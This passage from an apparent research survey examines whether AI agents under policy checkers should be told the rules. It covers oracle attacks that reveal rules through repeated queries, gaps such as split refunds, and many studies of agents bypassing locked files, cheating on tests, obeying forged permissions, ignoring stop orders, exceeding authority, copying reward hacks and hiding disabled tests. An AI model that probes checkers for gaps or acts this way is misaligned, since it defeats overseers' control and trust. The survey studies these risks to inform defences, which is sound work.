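The survey offers this mechanism to explain a result in *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026). The paper tested two small open models on retail and airline tasks and caught up to 94% of rule-breaking actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both successfully and within the rules. Among runs with at least one intervention, the success rate ranged from almost zero to 21%. The agents often made up a customer identifier to get past an identity check.

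But a verifier sent these agents a critique with each rejected action, and they could try up to three times per turn. After the third attempt, the system accepted the last proposal, even if it still broke a rule. So the study provides little evidence about blocking without an explanation, and its low recovery rates are some evidence that an explanation isn't enough. Those rates may be low partly because tasks that provoke a refusal are probably harder to begin with. The same small model also wrote the critiques and acted on them. Dantas and colleagues give the finding their lowest certainty rating because it rests on one study.

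In other experiments, agents repeated themselves more than they got steadily worse. After a bare refusal in LeanGuard, 30% of agents' next attempts were the same forbidden call. On Toolathlon, agents restricted to a fixed list of tools sometimes kept trying a missing tool until they hit the limit of 200 retries. *AgentLTL* (2026) reports much less repetition. When warned under rules about the order and number of actions, agents repeated the call less than 1.1% of the time. The warnings still lengthened some models' runs by about six to ten tool calls.

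Refusals could include an alternative. Sankar and colleagues wrote a program that searches for a small change that would make a denied call permissible. It found one for 88 of the 252 calls with a wrong detail, typically in two milliseconds. In 64 of these, the change was to send a refund to the original payment method. They ran the search after the experiment, so nobody knows whether agents would have used the suggestions. *Think Before You Act* (2026) describes a simpler option. If the checker flags the same call twice, the agent gets feedback to stop trying and reply to the user.

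The user also needs to know when the system refuses an action. In one of Zhang and colleagues' conditions, the system blocked an action but told the agent only on the next turn. In 70 of 86 such cases, the smaller model's reply read as though it had done the work. When the system told the agent in the same turn, this happened in none of 89 cases.

### Seeing an act before it happens

The governor learns of a planned act this way only if the agent asks about it. Kaptein and colleagues point out that an agent can skip a voluntary call to the policy engine. They think such calls encourage better behaviour, but that only enforced checks give a governor guarantees it can verify. An agent that expects the governor to object has a reason not to ask, so a log of questions would mostly record the plans of agents that want to comply.

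When the written rule forbids an act, the governor learns about as much from a blocked attempt as from a question. Questions add more when the rule permits the act. If an agent asked about paying two refunds of $350, the log would contain the plan before any money moved.

That helps only if someone reads the log in time and applies a broader standard than the written rule. The checker returns a yes immediately, so a company that reviews its agents' questions every Friday will learn of the plan after the customer has the money. It can then fix the rule, but too late to prevent the first loss.

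Questions might also reveal rules that are too strict. *NOMOS* (2026), which describes a system for turning written policies into coded ones, reports that one draft telecom rule passed all the formal checks but forbade a call that agents had made in 49 of 96 successful runs. The system found the error without any questions, by replaying records of agents that had worked without the rule.

Records of past actions, however, can't show the harmless things that agents never try because they assume the rule forbids them. A governor could learn about these only if agents asked.

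### Who would use the answers

Nobody seems to have counted how many agents would use answers to comply and how many would use them to exploit gaps, but the indirect evidence is mildly encouraging. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026) includes 165 customer-management tasks with explicit prohibitions. Agents kept to all the prohibitions in 91.2% of 2,640 trials, and most of their failures came from leaving required work undone. This result and the low rate of repeated violations in *AgentLTL* suggest that most agents on ordinary tasks stay within a rule when they can. But these tests gave agents little reason to look for gaps, and some agents do evade rules they know.

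A majority of compliant agents isn't enough in any case, because one exploited gap can cost more than many honest mistakes. Let *p* be the share of agents that exploit the answers, *h* the average harm each of them does with the answers' help, and *b* the average benefit from each of the others. Answering is worthwhile only if

(1 − *p*)*b* > *ph*.

Suppose one agent in 100 exploits the answers and costs the company $1,000, while the other 99 use them as intended and save it $5 each. The company loses $505 overall. The fourth claim therefore has to be about total benefit and harm, and no experiment has measured either for a question channel.

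Agents also don't divide neatly into those that comply and those that exploit. Gecko's judge fails an agent that refuses a request when the policy allows a compliant workaround. Most companies would want that, since an agent that gives up at the first obstacle is of little use. But the judge's verdict depends only on the policy as written. An agent that responds to a refused $700 refund by asking about two $350 refunds may be doing what such feedback encourages.

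A policy can also stop many attacks by an agent that knows the rules and wants to exploit them. Tiffany and colleagues' security test assumed that an attacker had complete control of the agent. Unless a simpler check settled the case, a simulated attacker received the policy and searched for permitted actions that would reach its goal. The policies ruled out 93% to 95% of attacks on AgentDojo, depending on the model, and 65% on the full Toolathlon benchmark, where the attacks used tools that the task itself needed.

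In 82.1% of the attacks that remained possible on AgentDojo and 84% on Toolathlon, telling proper from improper behaviour required judging meaning, which coded conditions can't do. Keeping the policy secret would do little against attacks such as emailing a false summary of a document. Reading the policy could help an attacker find rules that were looser than they needed to be, but these accounted for only 1.8% of the remaining attacks on AgentDojo and 16% on Toolathlon.

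These results make disclosure look less dangerous, but they don't measure its effect, because no attacker was tested without the policy. Each Sapien policy also covers a single task, so an attacker can use what it learns only during that task. By contrast, a company-wide refund rule may stay in force for months, and an agent can ask about it repeatedly.

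## Oracle attacks: what repeated answers give away

If an agent asks whether it may refund $300 and gets a yes, the answer reveals very little about the underlying rule. If the agent then asks about $600 and gets a no, the limit must lie between the two amounts, and further questions can narrow the range. In computer security, an oracle is anything that answers an outsider's questions about a secret, even if each reply carries only one bit, such as a yes or no. An attacker who bases each question on earlier answers can sometimes recover a whole secret from replies that look harmless individually.

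### Counting the possibilities

Ten yes-or-no answers can form 2¹⁰, or 1,024, different patterns. If a secret has more than 1,024 possible values, at least two of them produce the same pattern, and the questioner can't tell those two apart. In general, *n* yes-or-no answers can separate at most 2ⁿ possibilities, whatever the questions are.

The questioner reaches this maximum when every question rules out half of the remaining possibilities, which is easy to do with spending limits. If a company's refund limit is a whole number of dollars between 1 and 1,024, ten questions are enough to find it exactly. The sample policy of Raghav and colleagues allows an agent 50 advance queries per run. The answers can form 2⁵⁰ patterns, more than a million billion, so a cap of that size hardly protects a single number.

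A checker that gives reasons for its refusals can reveal more per reply than one that answers only yes or no. If it can return a yes or any of seven reasons for refusing, each reply has eight possible values, so four replies can distinguish up to 8⁴ = 4,096 possibilities, compared with 16 for four yes-or-no answers.

Some secrets take many more questions to uncover than the bound. If a rule permits exactly one of 1,024 actions, each "no" eliminates only one candidate, so a questioner needs 1,023 questions in the worst case instead of ten. Angluin (1988) proved the general result in *Queries and Concept Learning* that identifying one string of *n* binary digits can take 2ⁿ − 1 questions.

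How quickly an agent can find a gap by asking questions therefore depends on the rule's structure. An agent that thinks of paying $350 twice needs only one question to learn that the checker permits each payment. But it might ask thousands of questions without finding a gap that opens only for an unusual combination of customer, product and payment method, unless something else points the agent towards it.

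### Two cases from encryption

In the 1990s, a browser that opened a secure connection sent the server an encrypted secret value. The server decrypted it and returned an error if the result didn't have the standard format. The error revealed only that the format was wrong.

Bleichenbacher (1998), in *Chosen Ciphertext Attacks Against Protocols Based on the RSA Encryption Standard PKCS*, showed that an outsider could work out the content of an encrypted message without the key by sending a server many altered messages and observing which ones caused an error. In tests against a simulated server, this took between 300,000 and 2 million messages. Cryptographers already knew that an attacker could break such a system by getting the server to return full decryptions, but they often regarded the danger as theoretical because a server has no reason to return them. Bleichenbacher's attack needed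 only one bit per message, indicating whether it caused an error, and real servers did return that bit.

The remedy was to make the replies uninformative. Bleichenbacher recommended checking the integrity of a message (whether anyone had altered it) immediately after decryption, and warned against sending different errors for different failures. A colleague examined three servers. One checked only the format, another made further checks but still leaked information because it returned different errors for them, and the third leaked nothing. Identical errors may not be enough, because a server that takes longer to reject some messages than others reveals the same bit. The standard's next version resisted the attack, and according to *New Attacks on PKCS#1 v1.5 Encryption*, people who wanted to keep the old version received patches.

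*Security Flaws Induced by CBC Padding* (Vaudenay, 2002) describes a similar leak in another common kind of encryption, which handles messages in fixed-length blocks. The sender fills the last block with padding, and the receiver checks the padding after decryption. An error message, or even an ordinary acknowledgement, can reveal whether the padding was correct. Vaudenay calculated that an attacker would need about 1,024 questions on average to read each eight-byte block, far fewer than in Bleichenbacher's case.

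The receiver's response to an error determined whether anyone could use this leak. TLS, the successor to the protocol Bleichenbacher studied, ended the session after a padding error. Vaudenay calls this a "bomb oracle" because it is gone after the first no. By the counting argument, ten questions can then produce only eleven patterns of answers (a no at any of the ten positions, or none at all) instead of 1,024. The protocol for mobile phones, by contrast, sent a warning and kept the session open, so an attacker could keep asking. It did this because phones of the time were too slow to set up new sessions often.

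A company that ended an agent's run at the first refusal would also reveal less about its rules, but it would lose many runs to honest mistakes. And if the agent kept its notes, it could continue the next day, since the refund rule would not have changed.

Vaudenay first thought it excessive to require authentication, a check that a message comes from the expected sender and that nobody has changed it. After several lighter fixes failed, he concluded that receivers should check authenticity before they look at the padding. In *Side-Channel Attacks on Symmetric Encryption Schemes*, Black and Urtubia (2002) found the same weakness in several other padding schemes and also recommended combining encryption with authentication.

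These remedies remove the oracle altogether, and honest users hardly notice, because working software almost never sends a badly formatted message. Governors can't remove the oracle with so little harm to honest users, because honest agents are routinely refused and need to know what went wrong.

### When the rule is the secret

In the encryption cases, the answers exposed a message, but answers can also expose the rule that produces them. Angluin studies this as a problem in learning theory, in which a learner tries to identify an unknown set by questioning an oracle. In a membership query, the learner names one item and asks whether it belongs to the set. In Angluin's poker example, the learner names two hands and asks whether the first beats the second. An advance query has the same form. The item is the planned action, and the set is *W*, everything the written rule permits.

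Angluin also considers a more powerful question, the equivalence query. The learner proposes a complete description of the set, and the oracle either confirms it or returns a counterexample, a case the description gets wrong.

An oracle that returns counterexamples can reveal a rule in far fewer queries than one that answers only yes or no. Many access rules consist of alternatives, each with its own list of conditions. For example, a refund may be allowed if a supervisor has approved it, or if the customer has returned the goods and the order is recent. Suppose a rule has *m* alternatives built from *v* possible conditions, and meeting an extra condition never counts against a request. Angluin proves that a learner can identify the rule exactly with at most *m* + 1 equivalence queries and *mv* membership queries. With 21 alternatives and 40 conditions, that is at most 22 equivalence queries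 and 840 membership queries. If the oracle returns only yes or no, some rules of that size take more than a million queries.

Policy checkers for AI agents don't normally offer equivalence queries. But when an agent acts on a mistaken idea of the rule and the enforcement point refuses, the refusal is a counterexample. Angluin also shows that random examples with correct verdicts can replace equivalence queries if an account that is probably almost right is good enough. An agent that could read a log of past refund requests and their decisions would have something close to such a sample without making any queries.

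But an agent can exploit a rule without knowing all of it. Lowd and Meek make this point about spam filters in *Adversarial Learning* (2005). A spammer needs only one message that gets through and still sells the product, so Lowd and Meek measure an attacker's success by how far that message departs from the one the spammer wanted to send.

Lowd and Meek trained two types of filter on 500,000 emails that Hotmail users had sorted by hand. A simulated attacker then sent messages to a test account, saw which ones the filter blocked, and looked for a slightly altered version of a blocked message that would pass. It could change only certain words. The table gives the median number of messages it needed, leaving out the runs in which it never found a starting point (16% for one filter and 28% for the other).

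| Words the attacker could vary | Naive Bayes filter | Maximum entropy filter |
|---|---|---|
| 23,000 dictionary words | 261,000 | 119,000 |
| 1,000 common words | 25,000 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 random words | 23,000 | 9,000 |

In more than half of the runs, the resulting message cost at most 17% more than the cheapest one possible. In the worst run, it cost 50% more.

The smallest of these medians is far above 50, so a cap of 50 would have stopped the simulated attacker early. But these filters used almost 290,000 features, while a refund rule may have five conditions. Lowd and Meek also designed their method to be easy to analyse, and they expect attackers who know the field to need far fewer messages. The experiment is good evidence that an attacker can defeat a rule without learning all of it, but weak evidence about how many questions an AI agent would need.

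Splitting a refund is tempting because the customer still gets the full amount and it takes only one extra transaction. If the substitute paid the customer half as much, the gap in the rules would be much less attractive.

### What answers reveal about other people

Even when a rule is public, the answers it produces can still reveal secret facts. *Opacity Analysis in Trust Management Systems* (Becker and Koleini, 2011) gives the example of a hospital that keeps its patients' identities secret but publishes its rule for opening a patient account, which requires a certificate showing that the applicant is an adult. An outsider makes the same request twice, once with a specially worded certificate and once without it. The hospital's system grants one request and denies the other, and from the difference the outsider can conclude that Bob is a patient, which the outsider had no permission to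 ask about.

The example depends on certificates that contain their own conditions, which the system adds to its rules while it decides. Most systems that accept such certificates are vulnerable, according to Becker and Koleini's *Information leakage in Datalog-based trust management systems* (2011). A refund checker that receives only a customer, an order and an amount doesn't have this weakness, but it can leak information in a simpler way. If the company blocks all refunds to customers under investigation for fraud, an unexpected refusal of a $20 refund may reveal the investigation to the agent, and through the agent to the customer.

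Becker (2010), in *Information Flow in Credential Systems*, defines exactly what a questioner can infer. His definition of a policy includes both the rules and the facts they draw on. Two policies are equivalent for a questioner if their visible parts are the same and they give the same answer to every question the questioner can ask. A statement about policy *A* is detectable if it is true of every policy equivalent to *A*, and opaque if it is false of at least one of them.

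In the refund example, if only the investigation rule could block a $20 refund, a refusal makes the investigation detectable. If the refusal could also mean that the customer has used up the day's allowance, and the agent can't check this, the investigation is opaque.

Opacity is a weak guarantee, because one alternative explanation is enough, however unlikely. If 99 in 100 such refusals came from investigations, the agent would learn a great deal about a secret that still counted as opaque. Becker acknowledges that the definition concerns possibility, not probability. Becker and Koleini's method partly addresses this by constructing alternative policies that would give the same answers, so an analyst can judge how plausible they are. For rules written in Datalog, a simple logical language that underlies many policy languages, the method always correctly determines whether a given set of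 requests exposes a particular fact, and it was fast enough for medium-sized cases. A governor with rules of this kind could test them for leaks before letting anyone query them.

A governor might instead require that answers never depend on confidential facts. Becker considers this too strict. Suppose patients may read an entry in their own medical records unless it contains confidential information about somebody else. The correct answer to a patient's request then depends on whether the entry contains such information, so a hospital that wants this rule has to accept that a refusal reveals its presence.

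### Does the rule need to be secret?

Oracle attacks do harm only if the answers expose a secret worth protecting, and it isn't obvious that a rule is one. Cryptographers generally follow Auguste Kerckhoffs's nineteenth-century principle that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. One reason is that a leaked key is quicker and easier to replace than a whole design. In both encryption cases the design was public, and the attacks threatened only the messages.

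For governed agents, the principle suggests that revealing a sound rule does no harm. If the gap is empty, the governor would accept every action in *W*, so an agent that knows *W* perfectly has nothing to exploit. The governor would also have to accept every combination of those actions; otherwise an agent could still issue the two $350 refunds. On this view, a governor who worries about agents' questions should fix the rule.

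*Automated Certification of Authorisation Policy Resistance* (Griesmayer and Morisset, 2013) presents a tool that searches for cases in which missing information turns a refusal into an approval. In one example, an organization doesn't let people review documents submitted by someone of their own nationality. If the document comes from an Austrian, one coded version of the rule refuses Austrians and admits everyone else. A reviewer with both Austrian and French citizenship therefore gets in if the system doesn't learn of the Austrian one. When the tool finds no such case, it tries to prove that none exist, but sometimes it neither finds a case nor proves there are none.

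Another version of the rule admits French citizens and refuses everyone else. It passes the test, since leaving out a citizenship can never help. But it still admits the same dual national, who shares a nationality with the document's author and now doesn't have to hide anything. A proof about the code can rule out a particular kind of trick, but it can't show that the code matches the intended rule, because the intended rule isn't written in the code.

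This supports the main reply to Kerckhoffs's argument, which is that rules in natural language always have gaps. Schauer's account of rules and Sapien's test with a known policy, where most of the remaining attacks depended on meaning, also give reason to expect gaps. "Always" is probably too strong, since a rule that lets an agent only look up an order's status may have no gap that matters. But rules that give agents some freedom with money or data very likely have gaps, and an agent that knows such a rule can find them sooner.

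The principle still gives some reason not to rely on secrecy. Hiding a flawed rule delays the discovery of its gaps, but the delay helps only if the governor uses that time to look for them.

Some rules also contain secrets that better drafting can't remove. A bank that can't examine every transfer may examine only those above a certain amount. It knows that some fraud takes place below that amount, and the threshold works only while fraudsters don't know it. The threshold is more like a cryptographic key than a system's design, and the bank can change it overnight, but a single number is the kind of secret that an oracle exposes fastest. The threshold is much safer if the bank lets the transfer go through and examines it afterwards without telling the customer, who then gets no answer to learn from.

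Other people's data raises a similar problem. Even if the medical-records rule matched the hospital's intentions exactly, its refusals would still reveal that an entry contained something about another person. Kerckhoffs's principle gives no reason to disclose such facts, since the system exists to protect them.

### Refused attempts are answers too

A governor who decides that keeping the rules secret matters might forbid advance queries. Agents could still learn about the rules from their refused attempts, and they could do so freely unless the governor limits or punishes those attempts.

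*Strong and Provably Secure Database Access Control* (Guarnieri, Marinovic and Basin, 2015) demonstrates this with ordinary databases. A user is allowed to add entries to a table but not to read it. If the user tries to add a person who is already there, the database returns a duplicate error, which reveals that the person is in the table. The database has enforced its permissions correctly, in the sense that the user never read the table. Guarnieri and colleagues tried this on six database systems, including Oracle, MySQL and PostgreSQL, and none prevented it, even though other researchers had already described similar leaks. The paper also presents a design that does prevent it, with a mathematical proof that it does so.

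An AI agent can learn more about the rules by attempting an action than by asking whether it is allowed, because refusals in systems such as Claude Code include a reason. If a company banned questions but kept such refusals, agents could still use the more informative method.

Forbidding the agent from querying the rules does make probing harder, because each approved attempt would then issue a real refund, which would appear in the accounts. The agent also couldn't test the rules with made-up customers or orders.

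That difference matters most to an agent that wants to map out what the rule allows. It hardly deters an agent that just wants to get around one refusal, because the first successful attempt gives that agent what it wanted. An honest agent that only wanted to check before acting may lose the most.

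## What agents do once they know the rule

An agent that learns a rule forbids its planned action can drop the plan, ask a person for approval, or look for another way to get the same result. In 2026, several research groups put AI agents in this position and recorded what the agents did.

### A locked file, with and without a written rule

Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, tested what coding agents do when they are blocked from editing a file. Because agents may behave differently when they suspect a test, Lim and Neo took 100 recordings of real sessions between developers and a coding agent, cut each one partway through, and had a language model simulate both the developer and the computer from there. The agent under test had to change a particular file to build a feature, but its attempt returned an error because the file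 was read-only. A judge model then checked whether the agent had removed the protection or changed the protected content in some other way.

Agents that saw only the error message bypassed the protection in 87 to 94 of the 100 sessions, depending on the model. Lim and Neo then reran the sessions with a rule in the project's instructions that agents must not edit read-only files or change their permissions. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro stopped bypassing the protection entirely, but Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 still did so in 13 sessions.

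The comparison distinguishes misreading a rule from defying one. A permission error alone is ambiguous. Someone may have locked the file on purpose, or its permissions may be wrong, and fixing wrong permissions is a normal part of a programmer's job. The written rule makes clear that the restriction is deliberate. Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro left the file alone once they had the rule, so most of their earlier bypasses were probably misreadings. Kimi K3's 13 bypasses despite the written rule can't have been misreadings, although the rule did eliminate about six in seven of its bypasses.

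In one session without the rule, Terra correctly identified a setting as a deliberate protection, removed it, and worked on for another sixty messages without telling the user. It seems to have understood the lock without taking it as an instruction, so "misreading" may be a little generous. A written rule explains what a lock means, but it also shows that the project's owner cares about it, and the experiment can't show which of these stopped the agents.

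Kimi K3's violations also differed in kind. In one run, it called the rule a hard constraint and then reasoned, "I'm told not to modify it, I need to work around it". In another, it tried to unlock the file, reread the rule, and put its change in a file it was allowed to edit. Only the first is clearly defiance. The second looks more like a lapse, and a working enforcement point would have been enough to deal with it.

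Zero bypasses in 100 runs is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. The same model played the developer and judged the runs, and it comes from the same family as DeepSeek V4 Pro, which might bias the results in V4 Pro's favour. Neither problem could come close to explaining the gap between roughly 90 bypasses and zero.

The error message resembles an answer to an advance query that refuses without giving a reason, and the written rule contains what a good answer would have added. This is the best evidence so far that telling agents a rule can prevent evasion. However, the agents had the rule before they reached the locked file and didn't have to ask for it.

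### Keeping to the words

Lim and Neo credit the idea for the locked file to an earlier evaluation, whose results are less encouraging. It tested agents running Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 on bugs in a file that they couldn't edit and, unlike Lim and Neo's agents, couldn't easily unlock. The proper response was to stop and tell the user. After an ordinary bug report, the agents instead used a workaround to make the program pass its tests in 89% to 100% of runs.

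With an added sentence telling them not to edit read-only files, the two Claude models still used a workaround every time. GPT-5.4's workaround rate fell to 46%. Most commonly, the agent took the sentence literally, leaving the file alone and producing the same effect somewhere else.

These agents had found a gap in the rule without querying anything. The rule banned editing the file, but the user presumably wanted nobody to change what the file did. A longer instruction that also ruled out workarounds brought the Claude models' workaround rate below 25%, but GPT-5.4's rose to 94%. Judging by the transcripts, some agents seem to have misread the badly worded instruction as recommending a workaround. Only an instruction to stop and report the problem brought the rate to zero for all three models.

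If agents read a sentence this narrowly, they may read a "no" to a query even more narrowly, since it doesn't cover any of the substitutes. Telling the agent what to do instead is what worked here.

In *Every Model Cheats* (2026), Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues tested more models and varied how detailed the rule was. Each of 22 models attempted 23 security puzzles, in which the agent must break into a practice system to find a hidden code. The agents had web access and might find published solutions there. In one condition, they had no rule about looking up solutions. In another, the rule was simply to solve the puzzle legitimately and not look for the answer online or in the test's own systems. The most severe version listed the banned actions in detail, warned that the test was monitored, and threatened automatic failure. The table gives the share of puzzles on which an agent tried to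 cheat, for all models combined and for five individual models.

| | No rule | Plain rule | Detailed rule with a penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| All models | 33.0% | 18.6% | 8.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 65.2% | 8.7% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 56.5% | 30.4% | 8.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 30.4% | 69.6% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13.0% | 13.0% | 13.0% |
| Grok 4.20 | 52.2% | run excluded | 43.5% |

The agents in the no-rule column had a search tool, and nobody had told them not to look for the answer, so they weren't breaking any rule they knew about. As with the locked file, most of this behaviour disappeared once the rule was explicit, but some models hardly changed what they did.

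On average, models tried to cheat on far fewer puzzles with the plain rule than without a rule, but Gemini 3 Flash went from 7 puzzles to 16. Naming the forbidden routes might have drawn its attention to them, which is what a governor who withholds answers would fear. The increase could also be chance, because each model attempted each puzzle only once per condition, and at least one of 21 such comparisons is likely to look odd even if the rule has no such effect.

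The detailed rule combined an explanation with a threat, so its extra effect may come mainly from deterrence rather than knowledge. The cheating that remained under this rule shifted from searching the web towards looking inside the test's own systems, even though the rule banned both. Stating the rule didn't reduce honest work. Agents solved 26% of the puzzles cleanly without a rule, 36% with the plain rule and 34% with the detailed one.

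### When the notice arrives

Munirathinam (2026), in *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?*, studied notices that ask an agent to stay out of a system but don't block it. An agent with valid credentials logged in to a server to check its free disk space. On connecting, it received a notice that automated access was prohibited and that any AI agent should disconnect and tell its operator.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o-mini withdrew in all 20 of their runs, GPT-4o in 15 of 20, and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 11 of 20. None of them withdrew when a similar notice asked them only to slow down or take care, so they weren't just reacting to the presence of a warning. None told its operator about the advice to take care, so a governor can't count on agents to bring mild notices to anyone's attention.

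In another experiment, the order to stop came after the agent had begun a longer check of the server. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini never stopped in 40 runs. They didn't mention the order when it appeared in command output, but they always acknowledged it when it appeared in the conversation, usually after finishing the job. Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped in 16 of 20 runs when the order appeared in command output.

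The timing of a "no" mattered a great deal for the two OpenAI models. GPT-4o-mini always obeyed a "no" that came before it started and never obeyed one that came halfway through. This is a point in favour of advance queries, which can deliver the "no" before an agent has put any work into the task. But Gemini 2.5 Flash, if anything, obeyed more often when the "no" came halfway through, so the pattern isn't general. All these models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

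The result about unnoticed orders may matter less for queries. Like the order to stop, the answer to a query reaches the agent as tool output, but the agent is looking for the answer, whereas the order was buried among figures about memory and disk space.

Munirathinam also compared asking with enforcing. On a simulated task, six models stopped on their own in 28 of 120 runs. A program that ended the run as soon as the order appeared worked in all 120, a result its design almost guaranteed. So an agent's willingness to respect an answer cannot replace the second check at the enforcement point.

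### A definite no and a forged yes

Zhang (2026), in *The Troy Moment*, gave agents seven tasks that they couldn't complete within the rules. The tasks came from *ImpossibleBench*, a benchmark in which a program's tests conflict with what the program is supposed to do. Each task contained a real bug and a test that no correct repair could pass. The agent's instructions forbade changing the tests, and the opening message told it that the tests contradicted the task and that altering them was out of scope.

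This comes close to answering an advance query with a "no", because the agent received a verdict on one specific action before taking it. None of the three models (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.8 Flash) changed a test in 150 valid runs, even in the roughly one third of runs where the message reported that another agent had changed the test and gone unpunished. The 150 runs reuse the same seven tasks, so they are weaker evidence than 150 independent cases.

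In another 52 runs, the message included a forged claim that the agent's human principal had authorized the edit. Agents changed a test in three of these runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in two of the seven runs where it had a full set of programming tools, and in none of the seven where editing took more effort. Gemini 3.8 Flash did so once and reversed the change on its next turn. Claude Fable 5.1 rejected the claim every time, saying the message had no authority to override its instructions.

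These numbers are tiny, but they point to a risk in any system that answers agents' questions. If agents learn to treat a "yes" as final, an outsider who can imitate one can exploit that. Munirathinam saw a related effect with GPT-4o. The model obeyed the server's notice in all five runs that included no claim of permission, but ignored it in four of five when its instructions said the owner had approved the check.

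The wording of the rule also affected what the agents did once they gave up. Claude Fable 5.1 reported the conflict to a human in every run under Zhang's own instructions, but usually just stopped under the benchmark's wording, which told it to stop if it found a faulty test. A governor who wants to hear about rules that don't work probably has to ask for that explicitly.

Results from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) are harder to reconcile with 150 clean runs. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model tested sometimes tried to cheat in tests of hacking ability, although each task had a defined scope and rules. Some models considered in their written reasoning whether an action would be cheating, then took it. The Decoder describes cases where GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about a prohibited action before carrying it out, and where Claude Mythos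 Preview recognized the rules but made exceptions to them.

An agent makes an exception for itself when it grants itself the approval that a supervisor should have given. This differs from both misreading a rule and openly defying it. When AISI asked the models about their cheating afterwards, they described it as wrong less than half the time, and AISI thinks some may really have misunderstood what was allowed.

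The difference between the two studies is probably due in part to how specific the rule was. Zhang's agents had a single action labeled as forbidden. AISI's agents had a general boundary around a task that consisted of breaking into things, and had to work out which break-ins crossed it. A query about the particular action would supply the label, if the agent made one.

### When nobody has stated the limit

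Users often don't state a rule. For example, a user might ask an agent which emails could be deleted, and the agent deletes a few while making the list. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) treats such unrequested actions as a problem of authorization rather than skill, since the agent may have done the requested task well.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, measured how often this happens. They built 286 tasks from 44 documented cases in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions. Four models each attempted every task at both low and high reasoning effort in each of three software frameworks, for a total of 6,864 runs. The software didn't block the unauthorized action, and the agent could always finish the task without taking that action.

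Agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of runs, with rates ranging from 10.5% to 26.6% across the 24 combinations of model, effort and framework. More reasoning made almost no difference overall (19.3% at low effort, 19.1% at high). In matched pairs of tasks, agents overstepped more often under ordinary pressures (23.5%) than under instructions planted by an attacker (17.6%). All the tasks were derived from known failures, so the overall rate doesn't estimate how often agents overstep in everyday use.

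The agents could also ask the user questions. A language model played the user and replied only when an agent contacted it. It agreed to proposals within the agent's authority, refused those outside it, and never volunteered where the limit was. This setup is closer to a question channel than the experiments with LeanGuard and Sapien, although the agents asked the user, whose wishes define the intended rule, rather than a policy checker.

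Zhang, Li and colleagues found that agents consulted the user before finishing in 31.8% of runs. The agents overstepped in 14.0% of those runs and in 21.6% of the others. After the researchers adjusted for the model, framework, reasoning effort and type of task, the odds of overstepping were still about 40% lower in runs where the agent had consulted the user.

Asking may not have caused the whole difference. Agents decided when to ask, and runs in which an agent is being careful will tend to contain both more questions and fewer violations. Some tasks may also make the limit easier to notice, which would both prompt a question and prevent a violation. The adjustment accounted for broad areas such as travel or finance, but not for individual tasks.

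The 14.0% amounts to about 300 runs in which an agent consulted the user and overstepped anyway. Some of those agents may have asked about an unrelated detail. Others may have asked about the action itself, been refused, and then gone ahead or moved to a substitute. The published rates don't distinguish these cases, which would have very different implications for a governor deciding whether to answer.

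### Learning from someone else's refusal

Agents working in groups can learn from refusals that another agent received. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six models. The agents worked on shared problems and could see a record of their teammates' submissions. Some submissions cheated by passing an automatic check without solving the problem.

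Agents that rarely cheated alone did so most of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat. Vaid then changed only the label on the cheat. Nearly every agent copied the cheat when it was labelled as accepted, and most copied it even when it was labelled as rejected. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% of agents still cheated.

This is the closest thing to evidence that a refusal can spread the behaviour it was meant to stop. But the method that spread was in the rejected submission itself. An agent whose own attempt is refused already knows the method, so the main danger is letting other agents read the record. Many designs for governing agents include a log of refused requests, and a company that keeps such a log would be unwise to let its agents browse it.

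Zhang's agents ignored a report that another agent had broken the rule, while Vaid's copied what they saw. The instructions may explain the difference. The stricter version of Zhang's instructions said that another agent's behaviour never counts as permission. In at least one experiment, Vaid's agents were told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, which is close to inviting them to break the rule.

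### What the differences between models imply

Agents' behavior depends more on the model than on almost any change in wording. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that the security company launched in December 2026, measures how often agents built on 20 models cheat at ordinary tasks. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. At the high end, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports rates of 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The test has 25 scenarios and repeats each variant five times, so the margins of error are wide. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1% of runs, with an interval of 1.2% to 7.8%.

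Violation rates also vary widely in other tests. On *Instrumental Choices*, a benchmark of shortcuts that violate a stated policy, the rate was 17.3% for Gemini 3 Flash and 1.8% for Qwen 3.5. More capable models don't reliably behave better or worse. In *Chasing the Public Score*, Chen, Lau and colleagues found that stronger coding agents exploited a visible score more often when users pressed them for results, while AISI saw no clear trend in its own tests.

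The worst behaviour seems much rarer in real use than in staged tests, which are designed to give agents an opportunity to misbehave. Transluce's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* examined 8,600 real coding sessions and found severe evasion of monitoring in about 2%. In some of these sessions, the agent reasoned that it shouldn't disable a test and then quietly disabled it.

Such a ranking is a risky basis for deciding which agents may ask about the rules, because a single score can mislead. Gray Swan's score covers tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary, so it doesn't isolate violations of rules that the agent knows. Gemini 3.8 Flash ranked last on the tracker, but in Zhang's experiment it didn't change a test in any of its 40 runs without a forged permission. The tasks in the two evaluations were very different,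 and the clarity of the rule also differed.

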